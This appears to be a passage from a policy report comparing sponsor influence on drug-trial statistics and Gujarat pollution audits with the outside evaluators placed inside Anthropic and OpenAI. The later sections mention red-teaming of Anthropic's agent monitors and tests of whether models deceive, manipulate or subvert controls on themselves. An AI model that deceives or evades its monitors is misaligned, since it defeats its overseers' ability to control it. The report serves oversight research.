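The survey covered consultants, who often have other clients if they lose one, whereas an in-house analyst at an AI developer has only the employer. *Standards of Conducts for Biostatisticians and Stem Cell Researchers*, a paper on professional ethics, reports that statisticians' low position in companies and a hierarchical workplace can make it hard for them to speak frankly to their supervisors. That suggests that employees are under more pressure than consultants. They may still receive fewer explicit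 requests, because an employer can prevent unwelcome findings in less direct ways. The 24% figure therefore can't be applied to AI companies, even as a minimum.

### How sponsorship is related to results

Many statisticians presumably refuse improper requests, so the survey doesn't show how much published research is affected. Lundh and colleagues examined the research itself in 2017, when they updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Their review covered 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

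The results are risk ratios, which divide the share of sponsored studies with some feature by the share of other studies with it.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
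| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 out of 100 independently funded trials found that a drug worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored trials would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, so some of the bias came from how the researchers described their findings.

The row on harms is the most relevant to safety statistics, and its evidence is the weakest. Lundh and colleagues describe the harms results as similar, but with only four papers the confidence interval runs from about a third fewer favourable results to almost three times as many. They rate the quality of the evidence as very low for harms, low for conclusions and moderate for effectiveness. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the senior author, called the review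 "definitive evidence" of bias, a stronger claim than those ratings support. Companies may also choose to test drugs that already look promising, and those trials would have better results than average even if run fairly.

Reviewers usually judge a trial with a checklist. They ask whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether the staff enrolling patients could predict the next assignment, whether too many patients dropped out and whether the researchers reported all their planned outcomes. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, or keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. A reader relying on the checklist would have had no reason to trust the sponsored trials less.

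The tilt must therefore come largely from things the checklist does not cover, and the choice of comparison is an obvious candidate. Suppose an established drug helps 50% of patients at its normal dose and 35% at half that dose, and a company's new drug helps 45%. A trial against the normal dose would show that the new drug is worse. If the company compares it with the half dose instead, the new drug does better by ten percentage points, and a statistician who checked every calculation would find no error. Tesla's comparison of its cars with much older ones has a similar fault.

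Richard Smith, a former editor of the medical journal BMJ, has argued that companies get the results they want mainly by asking the "right" questions, since manipulating the results would be crude and easier to detect. The Cochrane review is consistent with this view but doesn't prove that the calculations were sound, because its checklist covers how researchers ran and reported a trial, and reviewers can't use it to find errors in the analysis without the raw data.

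### JAMA's rule, 2005 to 2013

From July 2005, the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) required an academic statistician to analyse the raw data of any industry-sponsored study that the company's own statisticians had analysed. The journal introduced this rule after several prominent trials had shown problems with data integrity, faulty analysis and incomplete reporting, according to *JAMA relaxes requirements on industry sponsored studies* (McCarthy, 2013).

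JAMA's editor, Catherine DeAngelis, explained the reasoning behind the rule in *JAMA urges journals to toughen data review* (O'Reilly, 2010). If anyone questioned an analysis, the editor could ask the dean of the statistician's university to review it, and the dean could discipline the statistician. The rule gave the analysis to someone whose employer had no stake in the drug, so DeAngelis did not need to assume that academics are more honest or more skilled.

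DeAngelis renewed the argument in 2010 because of Avandia, a diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen had led an analysis that linked it to a 43% higher risk of heart attack. The company responded by opening up the results of RECORD, a safety trial that was still running, and publishing them early. Internal documents later showed people debating whether the paper might misrepresent those results. The documents also cast doubt on whether the academics involved had seen enough of the data to reach their own conclusions. GlaxoSmithKline replied that the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had "independently verified" its analyses. Readers can learn little from such a statement unless they know what data the verifiers had and whether the verifiers could have published a disagreement.

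Statisticians were among the rule's strongest critics. Rothman and Evans (2005), in *Extra scrutiny for industry funded trials*, called it "manifestly unfair" because it judged work by who employed its authors. They thought it punished the innocent along with the guilty and insulted company statisticians. They also asked who would count as an academic, and whether an academic paid by industry would remain independent. They predicted that a small group of academics would make a business of approving company analyses, much as some experts do of testifying in court. The article disclosed that Rothman worked for a research organisation whose clients included drug companies.

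Molenberghs, Imrey and Drake (2005) wrote *Response to 'Conflicts of interest and independent data analysis in industry-funded studies'* on behalf of the International Biometric Society, which had about 5,000 members. They objected that JAMA required a second analysis only from industry, even though conflicts of interest can arise anywhere. For example, an academic whose career depends on a striking result also has a stake in the findings.

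I don't find the insult a strong objection, since companies have their accounts audited without anyone concluding that their bookkeepers are dishonest. The complaint about unequal treatment is better, but JAMA could have met it by extending the rule to everyone. Rothman and Evans made their most serious point a few months later, in *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies* (2006). They accepted that there were many examples of company misconduct, but asked in which cases the company's statistician had been responsible and which cases an academic reviewer would have prevented. If companies mostly get favourable results through the design of a trial, a second analysis of the same data will confirm those results.

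An international committee of medical editors rejected JAMA's rule, according to Times Higher Education's *Journals reject tougher checks on data*, so a company that disliked the rule could send its paper to another journal. *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the randomised trials with any commercial funding or support that JAMA and two rivals published in the three years before the rule and the three years after it.

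| Journal | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 107 | 63 | −41% |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 155 | 196 | +26% |
| The Lancet | 106 | 129 | +22% |
| All three | 368 | 388 | +5% |

Of the 44 trials that JAMA lost, only 10 were funded entirely by industry, a fall from 49 to 39. The other 34 had joint funding, or had received only materials such as free drugs from a company. Wager and colleagues found this surprising, because academics usually analyse such trials anyway and the rule should hardly have affected them. Companies may have taken their trials to the other two journals, or JAMA may have rejected more of their work. Wager and colleagues could not tell which, because they could not see which papers had been submitted. They also did not measure whether the trials JAMA published had become more reliable, which was the purpose of the rule.

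JAMA dropped the requirement in June 2013. DeAngelis's successor, Howard Bauchner, said the extra analyses had generally not produced "meaningful changes" in the results over the previous two years, according to American Medical News' *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013). Bauchner also thought other safeguards had improved. Policy & Medicine's *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials* (2013) reports that reviewers could more often compare a paper with the trial's protocol and analysis plan. JAMA still preferred academics to do the analysis.

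Bauchner's experience does not show that company analyses had been sound all along. Companies with doubtful analyses had good reason to avoid JAMA. Others may have taken more care because they knew an academic would check their work, in which case the rule improved analyses even when the check found nothing. Somebody would have had to re-analyse trials from journals without the rule to find out whether unchecked company analyses were sound.

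Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist, thought JAMA had put itself at a disadvantage for little gain. He told Gever (2013), in *JAMA Eases Stance on Trials from Industry*, that all the journals should adopt the same policy, as they had when they required researchers to register trials in advance, and that sharing the data was the best strategy. AI developers have the same freedom drug companies had, since they can usually choose which evaluators to work with and which benchmarks to advertise.

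### The re-analysis of Medtronic's bone-growth protein

Krumholz was already testing the alternative when JAMA announced the end of its rule. Two days earlier, two teams working through his project at Yale had published separate re-analyses of data on Infuse, a product made by the device company Medtronic. Infuse contains a manufactured protein, rhBMP-2, that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it to join vertebrae, as a substitute for bone cut from the patient's hip. American regulators approved it in 2002.

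In 2011 the spine surgeon Eugene Carragee and colleagues examined 13 papers on Medtronic's trials, which covered 780 patients treated with the protein. The papers attributed no complications to it. Carragee's team compared them with regulatory documents and later research, and estimated that 10% to 50% of patients had complications associated with the protein, depending on the type of operation. In 2012 staff of the US Senate Finance Committee reported that Medtronic had paid about $210 million to doctors who wrote such papers, and that its employees had helped draft and edit some of them.

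Medtronic responded to the criticism by giving Yale about $2.5 million for a re-analysis, along with the individual patient records from its trials. Yale held a competition and chose two teams, from the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University, which worked separately on the same records. Medtronic didn't choose the analysts or control their methods or conclusions. Yale also planned to make the records available to other researchers afterwards.

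The York team, led by Mark Simmonds, found that the vertebrae's fusion rate after two years was 12% higher with the protein than with hip bone, with a 95% interval from 2% to 23%. Disability scores improved by 3.5 percentage points more with the protein, which the team considered too little to matter to patients. Pain around the time of surgery was more common with the protein. Cancer was about twice as common, but the team called the evidence inconclusive because there were few cases and the interval ran from 0.86 to 4.54 times.

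Rongwei Fu and colleagues in Oregon were more critical. They judged the protein and hip bone similarly effective, and found more wound complications and difficulty swallowing when surgeons used the protein in the neck. They estimated that cancer was 3.45 times as common with the protein after two years (interval 1.98 to 6.00), but also warned that the numbers were low. They concluded that the protein had no proven clinical advantage, and that the early papers had misrepresented its benefits and harms by reporting selectively.

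The two teams had the same records, but only one found a statistically significant increase in cancer. They had included different studies and combined them differently, and with so few cancers, such choices can change the result. If Yale had hired only one team, the public would have heard either that the cancer risk was uncertain or that it had more than tripled. With both papers, readers could see how much the result depended on the analyst. The teams agreed on the main point, that the protein offered patients little or no meaningful benefit over hip bone and that the company-sponsored papers had made it look safer than it was.

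The York researchers also compared the confidential records with the published papers, in a BMJ article led by Mark Rodgers. The published data gave much the same answer on effectiveness as the full records, but the papers reported complications so incompletely and inconsistently that no review based on them could have assessed the risks properly. The problem was mostly omission, so an academic who repeated the calculations in one of those papers, using only the data behind its published results, could have confirmed them all and still missed it.

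JAMA's statisticians checked one paper at a time, after its authors had decided what it was about. The Yale project's teams at York and in Oregon had records from all of the company's trials and could ask their own questions. This difference partly explains why JAMA's rule seemed to achieve little while the Yale project found so much. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to release the records of every safety test it ran on a model, including tests missing from the system card.

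Even with full access to the data, a re-analysis cannot recover a complication that a doctor never wrote down, and the Oregon team noted that the original trials had not looked for serious harms thoroughly. The re-analysis also came late, after surgeons had been using the protein for 11 years. An AI developer would have replaced its model many times in that period, so a re-analysis would have to be finished within weeks to be of much use. Medtronic took part voluntarily after its reputation had suffered, and a company that nobody suspects has less reason to hand over its records.

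### The independent statistician on a monitoring committee

Medicine also separates the analyst from the sponsor while a trial is running. Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who review the results every few months. They can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment is doing harm, or if it is working so well that it would be wrong to withhold it from the other patients.

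To do this, the committee needs tables that compare the patients on the new treatment with the rest. Two statisticians usually share the work of preparing them. The sponsor's statistician writes the analysis plan and often the computer programs, testing them with made-up treatment assignments. An independent statistician outside the company then runs the programs with the real assignments and takes the tables to the committee. The committee normally tells the sponsor only whether to continue, change or stop the trial. In guidance from 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration advises sponsors to keep the people who manage a trial away from these interim comparisons.

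A sponsor that knew the interim results could change the trial in its own favour. If the drug was failing on heart attacks but doing well on strokes, the company could make strokes the main outcome and give a plausible medical reason. It could also enrol more of the kind of patients who seemed to be benefiting, or stop the trial when the results looked favourable. Even an honest team would find it hard to ignore the results when making such decisions. The sponsor's statistician attends the meetings where the company discusses changes to the trial, and one who knew the results might reveal a good deal to colleagues just by staying silent.

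Stopping a trial when its results look favourable is a particular danger because chance alone can produce such results. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If an analyst tests five times at equal intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Monitoring committees therefore demand much stronger evidence at early analyses.

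Early results from a trial of the weight-loss drug Contrave were misleading. Nissen, who had led the Avandia analysis, also led this trial, which tested whether the drug affected the risk of heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease in about 8,900 patients. After a quarter of the planned events, 35 patients on the drug had had an event, against 59 on placebo. The manufacturer, Orexigen, had access to these figures for its application to regulators, and in 2015 it published them in a patent document. By the halfway point, the totals were 90 and 102. Between the two analyses there had been 55 events on the drug and 43 on placebo, and the apparent benefit had mostly disappeared. The academics in charge ended the trial early because the disclosure had compromised it, so it never established whether the drug was safe for the heart.

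An outside statistician knows the trial less well than a company employee would. Some companies have preferred to use an employee who is cut off from the trial team, but the committee then has to trust a separation that it can't check. AI developers rarely have even this separation, since the staff who tune a model can usually see its test scores as they work. The test problems that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI are a partial exception.

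The independent statistician is shielded from the sponsor's questions but still faces financial pressure, because the sponsor usually pays the statistician and can hire someone else for its next trial. Monitoring committees have not tested whether this makes a difference, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested it with pollution auditors.

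## A randomised trial of auditor independence in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran in Gujarat with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. For about half of 473 industrial plants, they changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work. They left the other plants under the old rules, so they could see whether auditors report different numbers when the company they measure no longer hires them.

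### Readings just below the limit

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, a plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false readings. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

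Auditors and plants told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average. Doing the work properly would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. A teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016) quotes an official who had a "gut feeling" that some auditors were not doing their job but "had no proof". Plant owners disliked the system too, and in 2005 they sued unsuccessfully to end it, arguing that the regulator never did anything with the reports.

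The legal limit for particulates (fine dust and droplets) from a boiler's chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of that limit at 73% of plants, and readings above it at only 7%.

Such bunching can be innocent if plants clean up just enough to comply, or if the regulator set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. To test these explanations, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, unannounced. Only 19% of these repeat readings fell in the narrow band, and 59% were above the limit. There were also more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor protecting a client would have no reason to hide low readings, so some auditors were probably writing down a plausible passing value without measuring anything.

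### The new rules

The experiment covered plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules and 240 to the old ones. A plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random. The auditor got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings were. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when or where they would happen.

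In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant, they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading, divided it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, and averaged the results into one score. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed the same:

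0.5 × 52,500 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.25 × 35,000 = 45,000

The published formula has a small flaw. It averages positive and negative differences, so an auditor who reported one water pollutant too high and another too low by the same amount could still get a perfect score.

### More honest readings, and somewhat less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers compared auditors' readings with repeat readings under both sets of rules. The table covers all the pollutants.

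| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit according to repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Within the limit according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance thus fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the researchers could compare the same firm's reports under each. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors replacing worse ones. A stricter version of this comparison, which subtracts the repeat readings, found a difference in the same direction, but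 it uses far fewer measurements and the result is not statistically significant.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.41. This comparison left out plants in a parallel experiment, which had raised government inspections from two to four a year according to 3ie (2019), the study's funder.

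The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference in pollution, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had long records of violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants". But nearly all of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

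The share of readings within the limit hardly rose either, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters and most of them remained above it. When an inspector found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Honest reporting reduced pollution mainly where a heavy penalty was likely. The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

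### Which change made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, paying auditors from a central pool would not stop plants from looking for a lenient auditor. Without repeat readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and invent the numbers as before.

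The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later than the rest. Reported pollution under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old rules, just as the bonus began. Actual pollution is unlikely to have jumped at the same time, so the auditors probably became more honest. But the bonus was not randomly assigned, and the number of audit firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27 between the two years, so some of the jump could be due to the new firms.

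Italy provides separate evidence on random assignment. In 2011 it stopped letting mayors appoint the auditors of their towns' accounts and began assigning auditors at random. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used the reform's staggered rollout across towns to estimate its effect. Towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, especially where the old auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor. This suggests that random assignment can help without the other parts of the Gujarat package, although healthier budgets are only indirect evidence of more honest audits. The effect was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so random assignment may do little good if the auditor doesn't understand the accounts.

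### Whether the reform lasted

Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the package. According to 3ie, its revised scheme of January 2015 included random assignment, a preset fee and repeat checks by academics. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL mentions the accuracy bonus among the changes the regulator kept. J-PAL reports that software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the assignments. The regulator was still allotting auditors "through randomization" in 2020, according to a notice in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

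It is less clear whether auditors kept reporting honestly. India's national auditor, the CAG, examined audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on 26 industrial units, including power stations and refineries. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's resulting 2022 report, describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the regulator's inspections and continuous monitors. It also criticises the regulator for keeping the reports from the public and for not making auditors calculate each plant's total emissions, and concludes that the scheme's purpose "is defeated". The chapter does not show which readings were wrong or in which direction, and many of these units were much larger than the small and medium-sized plants in the experiment. Its findings are therefore not evidence that random assignment has failed, but they are a reason to repeat the 2013 comparison.

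The same chapter also shows that the regulator's testing did not keep up with the number of permits. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, permits under the main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964, while the samples the regulator analysed each year rose only from 19,567 to 24,542. Samples per permit fell from 2.1 to 0.8. Plants in the experiment had cut their pollution because they feared the regulator, and plants have less reason to fear a regulator with so little capacity.

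Other authorities have copied parts of the design. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to assign auditors to moderately polluting plants at random and to pay the auditors itself, while the plants pay the board a fixed annual fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment and let auditors on government assignments enter a site and take samples. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause lets a company assign an auditor itself. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence.

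### How far the result carries over to AI

The blog gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man and doubted that anyone needed a long, expensive trial to show that auditors do better when the firms they audit neither choose nor pay them. It pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works, but conceded that the trial had helped overcome resistance inside the regulator. The old system is close to current practice in AI, where developers usually choose their evaluators and often pay them.

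*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, cites the experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when they are paid from a pool of money distributed by the government. It concludes that companies should ideally neither choose nor pay their auditors. The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment's researchers raised the money themselves, and the results can't separate the effect of pooled payment from that of the other changes. Anyone who proposes pooled funding for AI evaluators should be cautious about citing the experiment.

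Repeat measurement would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. The auditors and the engineering colleges used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their readings usually meant that someone had cheated or been careless. AI evaluators could get similar checks on a mathematics test with fixed answers, or on a count of car crashes. But AI graders can disagree widely about free-text answers, and a bonus for agreeing with the most lenient grader would reward leniency. There is no instrument for remeasuring a judgement such as METR's guess about AI's share in Anthropic's acceleration.

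Random assignment also works best with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that AI auditors may come from a narrow group. If only four evaluators can test a frontier model, each will be assigned to the same developer about one time in four, so it will still have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, particularly if it hopes to sell it other services. An AI evaluation can also take much longer than three one-day visits. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, but longer assignments also give the auditor and client more time to become friendly.

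The experiment would be difficult to repeat with so few AI developers. Suppose six took part, three under each set of rules. There are 20 ways to divide them, so if the rules made no difference, the three with assigned evaluators would still all get more accurate audits than the other three one time in 20. Researchers could get a larger sample by assigning evaluators at random to individual models or tests.

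In Gujarat the regulator had also fixed the list of pollutants to measure, so a plant could not steer its auditor towards those that would make it look better. There is no such list of what to measure in AI audits. *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit of the hiring-software company Pymetrics in which the company helped to frame the questions. Assigning the auditors at random would not have removed that influence.

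The largest difference from AI evaluation is legal power, since Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that refused an audit. Even so, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that private auditors will have fewer conflicts of interest if a public body appoints them, but may get less access to evidence than the public body itself would. Most outside evaluators of AI have no public body backing them and see only what the developer agrees to show them.

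## The agreements that place outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the embedded evaluators who began working there in 2026, and no regulator assigned them. Both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily and negotiated the terms with them.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. He said the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman responded the same day by promising that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled support, although Nadella warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

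Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models through an API, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. An API lets evaluators see how a model answers, but not how the developer trains it, monitors it or uses it internally. Two short pilots had gone further. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues suggest judging later arrangements by whether embedded evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments.

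In late September, President Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the one-page document does not specify how to carry out the reviews, so almost any outside review would satisfy it. When OpenAI announced its agreements with evaluators in November, it cited the accord, as ITPro reports, but not Altman's more demanding promise. The blogger thezvi took this as a sign that OpenAI was retreating from that promise.

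### Bargaining over the right to publish

The pledges did not settle who would control the evaluators' reports. In a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, more than three weeks after Amodei had renounced it. One of them said that by October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past the issue.

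Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so the description may have been accurate for some. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

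Reuters saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. What the evaluator can publish under such a contract depends on how it defines "confidential". If the definition covers everything the evaluator learns on the premises, the developer can effectively veto publication of the findings.

The report on the Hugging Face attack shows how a developer can influence a text it cannot veto. OpenAI redacted non-public information from it, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access they eventually received. They also acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents,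 and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

They deserve credit for that admission, and the worry was reasonable. An auditor who wants to return next year faces the same pressure. Readers can't tell that an earlier draft was blunter, whereas a marked redaction shows them that a passage is missing. METR and Redwood could have published OpenAI's comments alongside their final text, though OpenAI might then have commented less frankly.

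### The companies' case for secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons to restrict what evaluators see and publish. A valuable training method may take only a few sentences to describe, and an evaluator who learns it will still know it when visiting a competitor. METR, for example, works with both companies. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who work on site are also likely to come across secrets unrelated to their assessment. Both companies are seeking very high stock market valuations, and a leak could cost their shareholders far more than an evaluator could repay.

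Publishing too much is harder to correct than publishing too little. Anthropic can later restore a harmless paragraph it redacted, but nobody can withdraw a description of a training method once rivals have read it. Some information would also help attackers, such as a detailed account of what a monitoring system fails to detect. Customers did not agree to let evaluators read their data. A company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders may also lose the right to keep that advice out of court.

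Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to a small group inside METR. The companies have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. However, staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and the second measure could make evaluators harder to find because few organisations can do this work.

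The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. According to Hindustan Times, for example, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned that some new model architectures, or internal designs, could make models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who can't examine the architecture can't check that warning directly. Letting a second evaluator check the redactions would help, but it would also add another possible source of leaks.

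### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on similar risks.

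Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic says it fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will still generally try to share relevant details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. In return, METR's team works under strict agreements. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

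Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that both have agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since a public complaint could embarrass it more than the passage would. But readers would still have to decide whom to believe without seeing the redacted text. The redactions in METR's November assessment show that even agreed categories can cover a lot of material.

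Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
- At the top tier, they have similar publication rights and near-employee access. Only METR has reached it.

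SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Starting with a trial period is sensible, because Anthropic needs to learn whether a new evaluator can keep a secret. But during the trial, when Anthropic can block an evaluator's report, the evaluator also has the strongest reason to please Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the criteria for promotion and basing them only on competence and security.

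Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The comparison holds for access, because a bank, like an AI developer, knows more about its risks than any outsider. It is weaker for independence, because a bank examiner represents a public authority and can do the job without the bank's continued goodwill.

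### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI set out its general approach in September in a document built around safety cases, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, made up of specific claims that evidence can test, that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. OpenAI wanted outsiders to examine whether the evidence holds up and whether its staff follow the conditions they have set. It also wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, which is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit.

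The agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, conversations with employees and disputes.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can test intermediate versions of the model, read records of its behaviour and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also tentatively agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

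Transluce, a non-profit, will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in trained models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that it controls the text of its report, but that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about such models. This restriction is serious because OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. However, the Safety and Security Committee, which is an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can bring it disputes over access or redactions.

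Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is one of the best terms in any of the agreements, because later evaluators could also use a public list of refusals to decide what to ask for.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. The work will mainly benefit OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This is useful safety work, but closer to consulting than to an audit.

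### Apollo's rule on conversations with staff

Apollo has negotiated the most detailed published terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, which involves testing four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
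2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims.

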